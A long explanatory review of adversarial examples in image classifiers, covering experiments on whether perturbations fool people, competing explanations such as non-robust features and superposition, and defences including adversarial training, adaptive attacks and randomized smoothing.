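In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) got much larger effects by using adversarially trained networks. They used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and allowed a Euclidean change of up to 30. A change of that size could shift every pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, or turn a black square 17 pixels wide white. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising objects.

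The researchers showed 119 people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine kinds of animal. Perturbations made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on the answers. When the perturbations were made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90 percent of answers named an animal other than the original. When the researchers designed these perturbations to make people see a particular animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within the same limit on how much the image could change, had no effect.

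Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so these results don't seem to depend on a very short glimpse. The method also worked when it started from random noise. People named the chosen animal in those images about 70 percent of the time, although the images for some animals weren't convincing.

It isn't clear that the participants were wrong. If a photograph of a dog has changed so much that people see a bird, "bird" may now be the right label, and a classifier that still answers "dog" would be wrong. But someone who looked for longer than 800 milliseconds might still see the dog.

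### Do people make the same mistakes?

To show that people and classifiers make the same mistakes, a study would have to find people confidently giving the classifier's wrong answer when a right one was available. Elsayed and colleagues came closest by showing people images briefly, but the effect was a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues found large effects, but their perturbations may have changed which answer was right. Even then, a perturbation had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected a second copy of the robust network.

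Another approach is to compare which images people and networks get wrong. If a person and a network are each right on 90 percent of images, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent, so they will match on 82 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they get exactly the same images wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies that used this measure and found that even robust networks differ from people in their patterns of errors.

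The more recent *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also concludes that a robust classifier does not necessarily categorize images as people do. In its experiment, 60 people chose between two categories for each image they saw, with no time limit, and rated their confidence. Each of the 1,008 images received ten judgements.

Evidence from brain scans is more favourable to robust networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) built models of the brain's responses from scans of regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that targeted perturbations produced brain-like responses in the models based on robust networks, but not in those based on standard ones. It also notes that the effect of such perturbations on a real brain is unknown, so the finding applies only to the models so far.

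### When are people not fooled?

Elsayed and colleagues point out that if an adversarial example must by definition differ from human judgement, none could fool people. They instead treated the label people gave the unaltered photograph as correct, and kept the changes small enough that someone with unlimited time would still give that label. The middle definition similarly needs to treat the answer people give when they can look for as long as they like as the right one. Someone who mistakes a spider for a snake after seeing it for 63 milliseconds is then wrong, because they would answer differently with more time.

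Even with this condition, some images have no single right answer. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), researchers used networks' uncertainty or disagreement to generate images of digits, then asked people which digit each one showed. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images, which they used to build a collection of images on which people's answers vary widely. If half the people see a 3 and half see an 8, neither answer can be used to call a classifier wrong.

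The small-change rule assumes that every image within the budget keeps its original label. For perturbations made with ordinary networks, the experiments mostly support this up to 16 brightness steps, because people made few errors when classifying single images. For perturbations made with robust networks, the assumption can fail badly at a Euclidean distance of 30. For comparison, a budget of 8/255 allows a distance of at most about 12 on photographs of the same size.

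The finding that people are not fooled is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody can run backpropagation through a brain, so all attacks on people rely on transfer from networks and may miss changes that would work. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds on how easily small changes can alter people's answers. If we scored people against the original labels, as we score classifiers, their robust accuracy at a distance of 30 would be at most about 10 percent.

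## Why do accurate classifiers have adversarial examples?

A faint perturbation rarely changes what people say a photograph shows, but it often changes the output of a classifier that gets 95 percent of ordinary test images right. Researchers have several explanations for this, and more than one may be true. The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about whether an adversarial example made for one network will also fool another, and whether a new network could learn anything useful from adversarial examples alone.

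### Linearity and tilted boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity. They argue that, near any one image, a deep network behaves much like a weighted sum, so thousands of tiny changes that push the sum in the same direction add up. This explanation correctly predicts that a single gradient step should fool many networks. It also suggests that less linear classifiers should be harder to fool, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) objects that such classifiers have not proved more robust, and that some adversarial examples lie where a linear approximation of the loss is wrong.

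Linearity isn't enough by itself to produce adversarial examples either. Suppose a weighted-sum classifier separates nearly black images from nearly white ones by their average brightness. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the average by only about 3 percent of the range, too little to get a nearly black image labelled "white". Adding more pixels doesn't help the attacker. If an image is twice as wide and twice as high and the weights stay the same size, the attack shifts the score four times as far, but the score also starts four times as far from zero. An attack succeeds only if the image is close enough to the boundary between labels, and linearity doesn't determine that distance.

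In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation, which they called boundary tilting, for why misclassified images might be close to correctly classified photographs. As Ilyas and colleagues summarise it, photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. The boundary between two labels has to separate the photographs within that part, but it also extends outside it, where it may pass very close to the photographs.

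Suppose images have only two values. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second is 0 in every photograph. A classifier that looks only at the first value gets every photograph right, and an attacker has to lower a cat's first value by 1 to reach the boundary between cats and dogs. A classifier that adds the first value to ten times the second also gets every photograph right, but lowering the second value by only 0.1 moves a cat to the boundary, because the boundary is tilted towards the photographs.

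Tanay and Griffin attribute this tilt to overfitting, in which a network fits accidental details of its training images. If so, better training methods might remove it. On this view, the perturbation also carries no information about cats or dogs, since the second value is always 0 in real photographs. A new network that learned from such perturbations would therefore do badly on ordinary images.

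### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many perturbations do carry information. They call any function that turns an image into a number a feature, so a feature might measure how furry the image looks. In the simplest case there are two labels, written y = 1 and y = −1, and each feature f is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

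average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted perturbation:

average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label's sign on 80 percent of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a perturbation can shift the feature by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.5. If the shift can be 2, enough to turn 1 into −1, its usefulness under attack falls to −1.4. The feature is then called useful but non-robust, because it helps on unaltered images but relying on it under attack is worse than ignoring it.

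Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to the pixels. A non-robust feature is more like a very faint pattern that predicts the label but is easy to hide or replace. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature in proportion to how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favor the ear for being harder to alter.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple mathematical case in which the images with each label follow a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose feature A averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two vary independently, a classifier that uses A alone is right 84 percent of the time. The most accurate classifier computes A + 40B and is right 98.7 percent of the time. It gives B a large weight because B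 varies so little within each label, even though its averages for cats and dogs are close together.

The heavy weight on B that makes this classifier accurate also makes it fragile. A typical cat has a score of 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and lowering B by slightly more than 0.125 makes the score negative. An attacker would have to lower A by more than 1 to fool the classifier that uses only A. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training makes a classifier of this kind act as though every feature were noisier than it is. This hardly changes the weight on A but greatly reduces the weight on B, so the classifier becomes more robust and less accurate.

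### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real perturbations contain useful features by training a network only on adversarial examples with apparently wrong labels. They made these examples using an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a new label and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make the network give that label. The Euclidean size of the change was at most 0.5, or about 2 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. They then stored the altered image under the new label, so a picture of a cat that the network now classified as "deer" was labeled "deer" in the new collection.

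They trained a new network from scratch on this collection, then tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. In one version, they picked each new label at random. In the other, they moved every label one place along the list, so all cats became "deer". The fixed shift is a harder test, because a network that learned from what people can see in the training images would, for example, call every cat in the test set a deer.

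| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (percent) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, labels shifted by one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's labels into nine broader ones, such as "dog" and "fish". Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10 percent accuracy, so the new network had learned a lot about ordinary images without seeing any that a person would call correctly labelled. On a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, the network trained with random labels scored 55 percent, and the one trained with shifted labels scored 44 percent.

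With shifted labels, the new network gave the shifted label for 16.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, and the new network gave the correct label for only 5.8 percent of images and the shifted one for 65.5 percent. This control shows that a network learns the right labels from small changes only if those changes come from a network that relies on non-robust features.

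The result is hard to explain if perturbations only exploit meaningless tilts in the boundary. It also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which overfitting doesn't easily explain. Networks trained on similar images may learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the collection with shifted labels. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the pattern their explanation predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

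### Removing the non-robust features

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They used an adversarially trained network, which should depend mostly on robust features, and for each CIFAR-10 image they recorded the outputs of the last layer before the class scores. They then changed the pixels of another training image, chosen at random, until it produced nearly the same outputs, and gave the result the first image's label. Because the second image was chosen at random, any features left over from it shouldn't help to predict that label.

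They trained a new network on these images without any adversarial examples. As a control, they made a second set of images using an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's original test images, along with robust accuracy for two Euclidean budgets.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy (percent) | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
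|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Ordinary training, images from the robust network | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Ordinary training, images from the ordinary network | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network, and changing only the images can make the network much more robust. But an adversarially trained network determined what stayed in the new images, so they contain information about which features survive attack. The experiment shows that the choice of images matters, but it doesn't show that the original images are the only cause of fragility.

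Some mathematicians have proved that, for certain kinds of high-dimensional data, any boundary between classes lies close to a large share of the inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this can't fully explain adversarial examples on standard image collections, where researchers do train reasonably robust networks. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to a shortage of data. In one theoretical model, a single example is enough to train an accurate classifier, but training a robust one takes a number of examples proportional to the square root of the number of pixel values. Ilyas and colleagues say this fits their own account, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features learns less from each image.

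### Does the first network leak its knowledge?

The online journal Distill published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the perturbations weren't needed to get such a result. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only briefly, until it got 63.1 percent of the test images right. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 training images that the first had labelled wrongly, using those wrong labels. The new network got 49.7 percent of the test images right, even though its training images were unaltered.

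Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the trained network that produced them. Researchers use the term "distillation" for training one network on another's outputs. In one of his examples, a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.1 percent accuracy labelled pictures of clothes as digits, calling a dress an "8", for instance. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels then read 91.04 percent of real digits correctly.

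Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They agreed that something passes from one network to the next, but said it must be features. The two networks can have different designs, so the new one can't simply be copying the old one's weights. If adversarial examples exploited only patterns that don't help on new photographs, the new network would learn those patterns and do badly on the test.

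They also suggest what leaked in Wallace's experiment. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse in a field "frog". The new network can learn this association from the horse, which helps it classify real frogs because many of them have green backgrounds. This explanation doesn't work for the collection with shifted labels. There, an image's visible contents consistently suggest the wrong label, so what helps the new network must come mainly from the perturbation. Wallace's result makes learning from wrong labels less surprising, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion about non-robust features.

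A different kind of leak does affect the collection with random labels. A perturbation can make a cat's ears slightly more dog-like, even though it can't turn them into a dog's. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the attack raises the feature's usefulness for predicting them from 0 to 0.1, and a network with thousands of images could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88 percent accuracy obtained with random labels.

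If the labels are swapped instead, the same feature has a usefulness of −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. It still points to the wrong label, so a network that used it would do worse on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the version with shifted labels partly to rule out this kind of leak, so its accuracies, 43.7 and 64.4 percent, are the better evidence for non-robust features.

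### What non-robust features might be made of

Another reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), looked for non-robust features that are weighted sums of the pixels. Goh took the main directions in which CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs vary. The directions that captured fine detail were less robust, but they were also less useful. None was clearly both useful and non-robust by itself, so Goh built such features in two ways.

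An *ensemble* combines many weak, fragile features. If 25 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.1, their sum has a usefulness of 2.5. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation, √25 = 5, gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.5. As in the argument from linearity, many individually negligible contributions add up, but here their total also helps on ordinary photographs.

A *containment* mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9 and the fragile one is noise. A mixture of 0.6 times the first and 0.8 times the second has a usefulness of 0.54, but an attacker can reverse the mixture's sign by changing the noise. The mixture counts as a useful, non-robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Goh regards this as a flaw in the definition.

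Engstrom and colleagues accept the point about the definition but argue that containments can't explain their experiment. An attack on a containment would change only the noise and leave the useful part tied to the original label. A new network trained on the collection with shifted labels would then learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label and would fail on ordinary images. The networks did well on those images, so the features they learned must have been closer to ensembles.

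*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, so the two kinds may be less separate than these experiments suggest. If that is right, a perturbation that looks like noise may be a faint version of something a person could recognise at full strength, and removing non-robust features may also damage robust ones.

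Some adversarial examples seem to involve no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and from which a new network can't learn anything about ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues report that standard networks were robust on an artificial task he built, unless some training labels were wrong or the network overfitted. They argue that fixing bugs such as overfitting won't be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because networks will still learn useful patterns that are easy to reverse. They say they never claimed that every adversarial example comes from useful features, or that the data is the only cause.

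### Texture and fine detail

Textures are obvious candidates for non-robust features if those features are faint patterns spread across a picture. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely too much on texture and too little on shape. Ilyas and colleagues report that Geirhos's group made a version of ImageNet with the texture information removed, and that training on it made networks more resistant to some kinds of image corruption.

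Texture bias fits the finding that adversarial perturbations often look like fine noise. A slight change to each pixel can disguise a fine texture, but it can't change the outline of an elephant. Communications of the ACM also describes work at Carnegie Mellon University in which filtering out the finest detail made networks less accurate, which means this detail helps them classify ordinary pictures.

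But texture differs from non-robust features. People can see fur or tree bark, while many of the patterns that networks use are too faint for anyone to notice. A network that resists blur or static may also still be fooled by perturbations that somebody has searched for. And some attacks don't depend on fine detail. One defence used a generative adversarial network to rebuild each image without the fine noise, and it worked until other researchers beat it with changes on a larger scale. Texture bias therefore probably accounts for some non-robust features, but not for all adversarial examples.

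### Patterns made by the processing

Buckner proposes that some non-robust features are artefacts, whereas the debate so far has treated a pattern as either real information about the world or meaningless noise. He defines artefacts as systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, can reveal a bright light near the edge of a photograph, but people would be wrong to take it for an object in the scene.

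A mathematical example is closer to what networks do. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from one level to another, the sum overshoots there by about 9 percent of the jump's height. Using 125 waves instead of 5 squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong value for the signal there. A doctor could use it to time a heartbeat, but could be badly misled when measuring the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker.

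If some non-robust features are like this, the experiment with wrong labels doesn't settle whether we should trust them. It shows only that they predict labels on images from the same source. An artefact can do that too, and then fail when circumstances change.

Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The second claim implies that emeralds will be blue after that date, but everyone expects them to be green. Goodman found it surprisingly hard to explain why we are entitled to prefer "green", beyond the fact that we are used to it.

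W. V. Quine, another philosopher, suggested that evolution has shaped us to notice features that helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust those features. Non-robust features have no such support, since people can't see them. But Quine also expected mature sciences to replace our instinctive categories with whatever predicts best. Many birds see colours in their plumage that people can't, and networks may also pick up real patterns that we miss. We can't use a test set to find out which non-robust features are like the birds' colours and which are like grue, because both kinds fit the images collected so far.

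Buckner suggests comparing networks with very different designs and settings. If they all find the same feature in the same data, it is less likely to be an artefact. Transfer between networks is only weak evidence of this sort, because most image networks share training methods and often training images. He also suggests sorting features into types and finding out which design choices produce each type. He thinks containments look like unwanted artefacts, because the robust part alone would predict at least as well.

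### Networks with random weights

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) proves that a convolutional network can be sensitive to tiny changes in its input before it has learned anything. The proof covers networks whose weights are set randomly, as is usual before training, and which choose between two labels by the sign of a single score. Earlier proofs covered networks without convolutions, and a 2025 proof for convolutional networks needed larger changes.

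The theorem takes any fixed input whose values lie between −1 and 1. With a probability of at least 95 percent over the choice of weights, one step along the gradient changes the network's answer, and the length of that step stays below a constant however large the image is. The constant depends on the number of layers and on the non-linear function between them. The proof assumes that:

- the number of layers is fixed, and the number of values per position doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next;
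- the image, and with it the number of positions, is large enough;
- the function between layers is smooth, which excludes the common choice of replacing negative numbers with zero. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for that function too.

A constant length is tiny for a large image. If an image x has d values, most of them well away from zero, its own Euclidean length ‖x‖ grows like √d. The change needed is therefore at most about:

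‖x‖ / √d

For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. If the constant were 1, spreading the change evenly would move each pixel value by 1/388, or less than one brightness step. Daniely and Mehalel don't calculate the constant, so this illustrates the scale and isn't a prediction for any actual network.

The three main steps of the proof show that, with high probability, the score is within some number a of zero, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the image. Suppose a is 1, C is 2, and the score starts at 1. Within a distance of 1, the gradient's length is then at least 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. Following the gradient downhill for that distance lowers the score by at least 4/3, to −1/3 or less, so the label changes.

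The third step is, in effect, that the network is nearly linear around the image. The theorem therefore supports Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, at least for random networks, and it shows that sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't require non-robust features in any data.

The theorem about random networks doesn't extend to trained ones. Training changes the weights so they are no longer independent random numbers, and it usually moves the scores of photographs away from zero. It could make a network more or less sensitive than it was at the start, and adversarial training evidently makes it less so. A random network also hasn't learned to label images correctly, so a changed label shows instability rather than a mistake. The theorem also doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks with separately drawn weights should be sensitive to unrelated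 changes. Something that trained networks have in common, such as their data, has to explain transfer.

### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 neurons can represent 20 features without overlap by giving each its own direction in the space of the neurons' outputs. It can also store 100 features if only a few are active in any one image, but then their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. When one feature becomes active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

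On ordinary images, this interference is small, and the network can learn to ignore activity below a threshold. An attacker can make it large by slightly activating many features at once. Suppose a "dog" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features, and the attacker activates each of those by 0.1. Each adds only 0.005 to the apparent activity of "dog", but together they add 0.5. This is similar to the argument about pixels, but applied to features inside the network, and the attacker can do it at each layer.

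Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that compress 100 numbers into 20 and reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the numbers were zero, since a network can pack more features together if they are rarely active at the same time. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a dip where features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks. In one pair they compared, the average interference was about twice as high in the network without adversarial training.

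No one can yet measure superposition directly in a full-size image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They took versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training and trained a second program to describe each layer's activity using only a few features at a time. The descriptions were more accurate for the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. They also found that attacking images with projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

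The evidence from the artificial networks is fairly strong, because the researchers could change superposition and watch what happened. The evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker, because adversarial training may make a network drop non-robust features, leaving fewer features to share the neurons. The descriptions would then become more accurate even if superposition had nothing to do with the original weakness. The evidence from counting active features is also mixed, since the fast gradient sign method raised the count only from 126 to 128, even though one-step attacks like it fool many networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks, or rule out other causes.

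### Which accounts fit together?

Linearity, non-robust features and superposition are compatible explanations, because they concern different parts of the same process. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and training makes the network use them. The network may store these patterns in overlapping directions, and near any image their effects add up almost linearly. The network's use of faint patterns could also explain the high-dimensional regions that Salvatore and colleagues describe, since a network that responds to many such patterns can reach high confidence from almost any starting input.

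Overfitting can explain some adversarial examples, but the experiment on shifted labels conflicts with the idea that it explains all of them. Nakkiran's examples show that bugs of this kind exist, but those examples don't transfer between classifiers, so such bugs can't explain the attacks that do. Proofs that no classifier can be robust conflict more directly with the evidence, since an adversarially trained classifier still gets 70.9 percent of CIFAR-10 images right under perturbations of a size that makes an ordinarily trained one get every image wrong.

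Researchers also disagree about where the fault lies. Ilyas and colleagues see nothing wrong with networks learning to use whatever predicts the label. They see a conflict between the useful patterns in the data and people's idea of which images are similar. Oscar Deniz, a researcher at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, told Communications of the ACM that the problem is "not in the data, but in the current forms of machine learning". The second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't settle the disagreement, because they produced the robust images with a network that had learned in a different way.

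The accounts also differ on how much accuracy a network should lose as it becomes robust. If non-robust features are separate patterns in the data, a robust network of any size has to give up the information in them. If the problem is that features share neurons, a larger network has more room to keep them apart and should lose less accuracy. Comparing networks of different sizes could help distinguish the two accounts, but only if the networks train on the same images, since extra data would also make up for some of the lost information.

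## Can classifiers be made to resist, and do the newest models?

The most dependable defence so far is adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it as it trains. It has improved a lot since 2017, but it needs far more computation than ordinary training and still leaves many images open to attack. Commercial multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, also remain easy to mislead. In tests from August 2026, attackers got five of them to describe most of the altered photographs as something else.

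### Training on the worst case

Madry, Makelov and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

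minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Suppose one network gives the right label a confidence of 0.99 on a photograph, but only 0.05 after the worst permitted change. Another gives it 0.85 before the change and 0.60 after. Ordinary training favors the first network, because its loss on the unaltered photograph is 0.01 and the second network's is 0.16. Adversarial training uses the loss after the worst change, which is 3.00 for the first network and 0.51 for the second, so it favors the second.

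The program runs projected gradient descent on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The worst perturbation shifts a little whenever the weights change, but Danskin's theorem shows the program can ignore this shift when it computes the gradient. The theorem assumes that the search found the true worst case, which projected gradient descent can't guarantee. Madry and colleagues restarted the search from many random points and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests gradient methods wouldn't find anything much worse.

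Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Madry and colleagues used seven steps per batch on CIFAR-10, which makes training take roughly eight times as long. The table shows the results of three kinds of training for the same large network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Trained on | Clean accuracy (percent) | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under a multi-step attack |
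|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Multi-step adversarial examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Multi-step training lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by about 8 points. Network size also mattered. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks learned nothing useful from strong adversarial examples, although they learned the digits well from ordinary images.

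The protection is also narrow. It may not extend to a sticker, a line drawn across a digit, or the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A. In a deepfake detector, it may not extend to a new collection of fakes.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

The network trained on one-step examples correctly classified 95.1 percent of images altered by the one-step attack, but only 90.3 percent of unaltered images. It had apparently learned to recognise the marks that the attack leaves. A multi-step attack still fooled it every time, so testing it with only the one-step attack would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

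Many published defences failed in a similar way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's designers claimed it could resist an attacker with white-box access. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks that the researchers designed for those seven defeated six completely and one partly.

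A simple defence of this type rounds every pixel value to the nearest quarter before the network sees it. If a pixel has the value 0.55, the network receives 0.5, and it still receives 0.5 if the pixel rises to 0.56. The gradient is therefore zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. But the network behind the rounding is as fragile as before. Raising a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 changes the value the network receives from 0.5 to 0.75, so the rounding can enlarge the attacker's change. An attacker can get a usable direction again by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

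Other defences resized the picture at random or switched off random parts of the network, so the gradient was different each time. Attackers can get around this by averaging over many random draws, just as averaging over many views made the printed turtle fool the classifier from most angles. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that didn't depend on hidden gradients, and the new attacks didn't push its robustness below what Madry and colleagues had claimed.

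Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took thirteen defences from major conferences, most of which had already been tested this way, and got around all of them. The inventors had often used attacks that were too weak or aimed at the wrong part of the system.

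Adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, are necessary because an attack that ignores the defence gives only a loose upper limit on robust accuracy. Attackers can also read the paper describing a defence before they design their attack.

Some results show that a test was weak, without any need for a new attack. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so an attack's success rate should rise, or at least not fall, as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget it should reach 100 percent, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. An attack that takes many steps should also succeed more often than one that takes a single step. If a result breaks one of these rules, the attack's search has probably got stuck.

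### A guarantee from a majority vote

A defence can escape this contest if someone proves how much change it withstands. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved this for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and answers with the most common label. The noise for each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

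Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the majority answer stays the same for every perturbation whose Euclidean size is less than:

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share lies. It converts 50 percent to 0 and 90 percent to 1.28.

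If σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "dog" and 10 percent "cat", then R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. No perturbation smaller than that can change the answer.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the photograph, and moving the photograph moves the whole cloud by the same amount. In the worst case for the defender, all the copies labelled "cat" lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction the attacker moves the photograph. If 10 percent of the copies are beyond the boundary, it is 1.28 standard deviations from the cloud's centre, a distance of 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. A change of 0.2 leaves the centre 0.12 from the boundary, and 68 percent of the copies are still labelled "dog". The vote is tied only when the change reaches 0.32.

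Nobody knows p₁ exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and allows for sampling error. If all of 100 noisy copies are labelled "dog", the true share is at least 93.3 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, and R is 0.375. If all of 1,000 copies are labelled "dog", R rises to about 0.62. A useful guarantee for a single picture can therefore require running the network thousands of times.

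Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49 percent of ImageNet test photographs against perturbations with a Euclidean size below 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.5 can change one value by half its range, or every value in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by about a third of a brightness step. More noise allows larger guarantees but makes the pictures harder to classify. In the dog example, a CIFAR-10 image would be safe if every pixel value moved by up to about 1.5 brightness steps, far below the common limit of 8.

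The proof guarantees only that small changes to an image won't change the answer, which may still be wrong. If the majority vote labels a dog as a cat, it will label every slightly altered copy as a cat too. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as stickers.

### The best scores on small changes

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, to make the results of different defences comparable. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. The ranking mostly leaves out defences that rely on randomness or have zero gradients, because a fixed set of attacks tends to overestimate their robustness. Its figures are still upper limits on robustness, but they are much harder to inflate than results from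 a defence inventor's own attack.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of about 74 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three percentage points above the previous record. Their network's clean accuracy was about 94 percent, so making it robust reduced clean accuracy much less than in 2017. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network size, though, because they also trained on many generated images.

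*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then claimed records for accuracy under attack of 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10 and 62.12 percent on ImageNet. The two figures aren't comparable because the ImageNet test limits the attacker to smaller pixel changes, of at most 4/255. The method blocks small variations in the features inside a network that has already had adversarial training. This could also hide gradients, so the gain of a point or two over Bartoldson and colleagues needs adaptive testing more than most. Later entries may have beaten these records.

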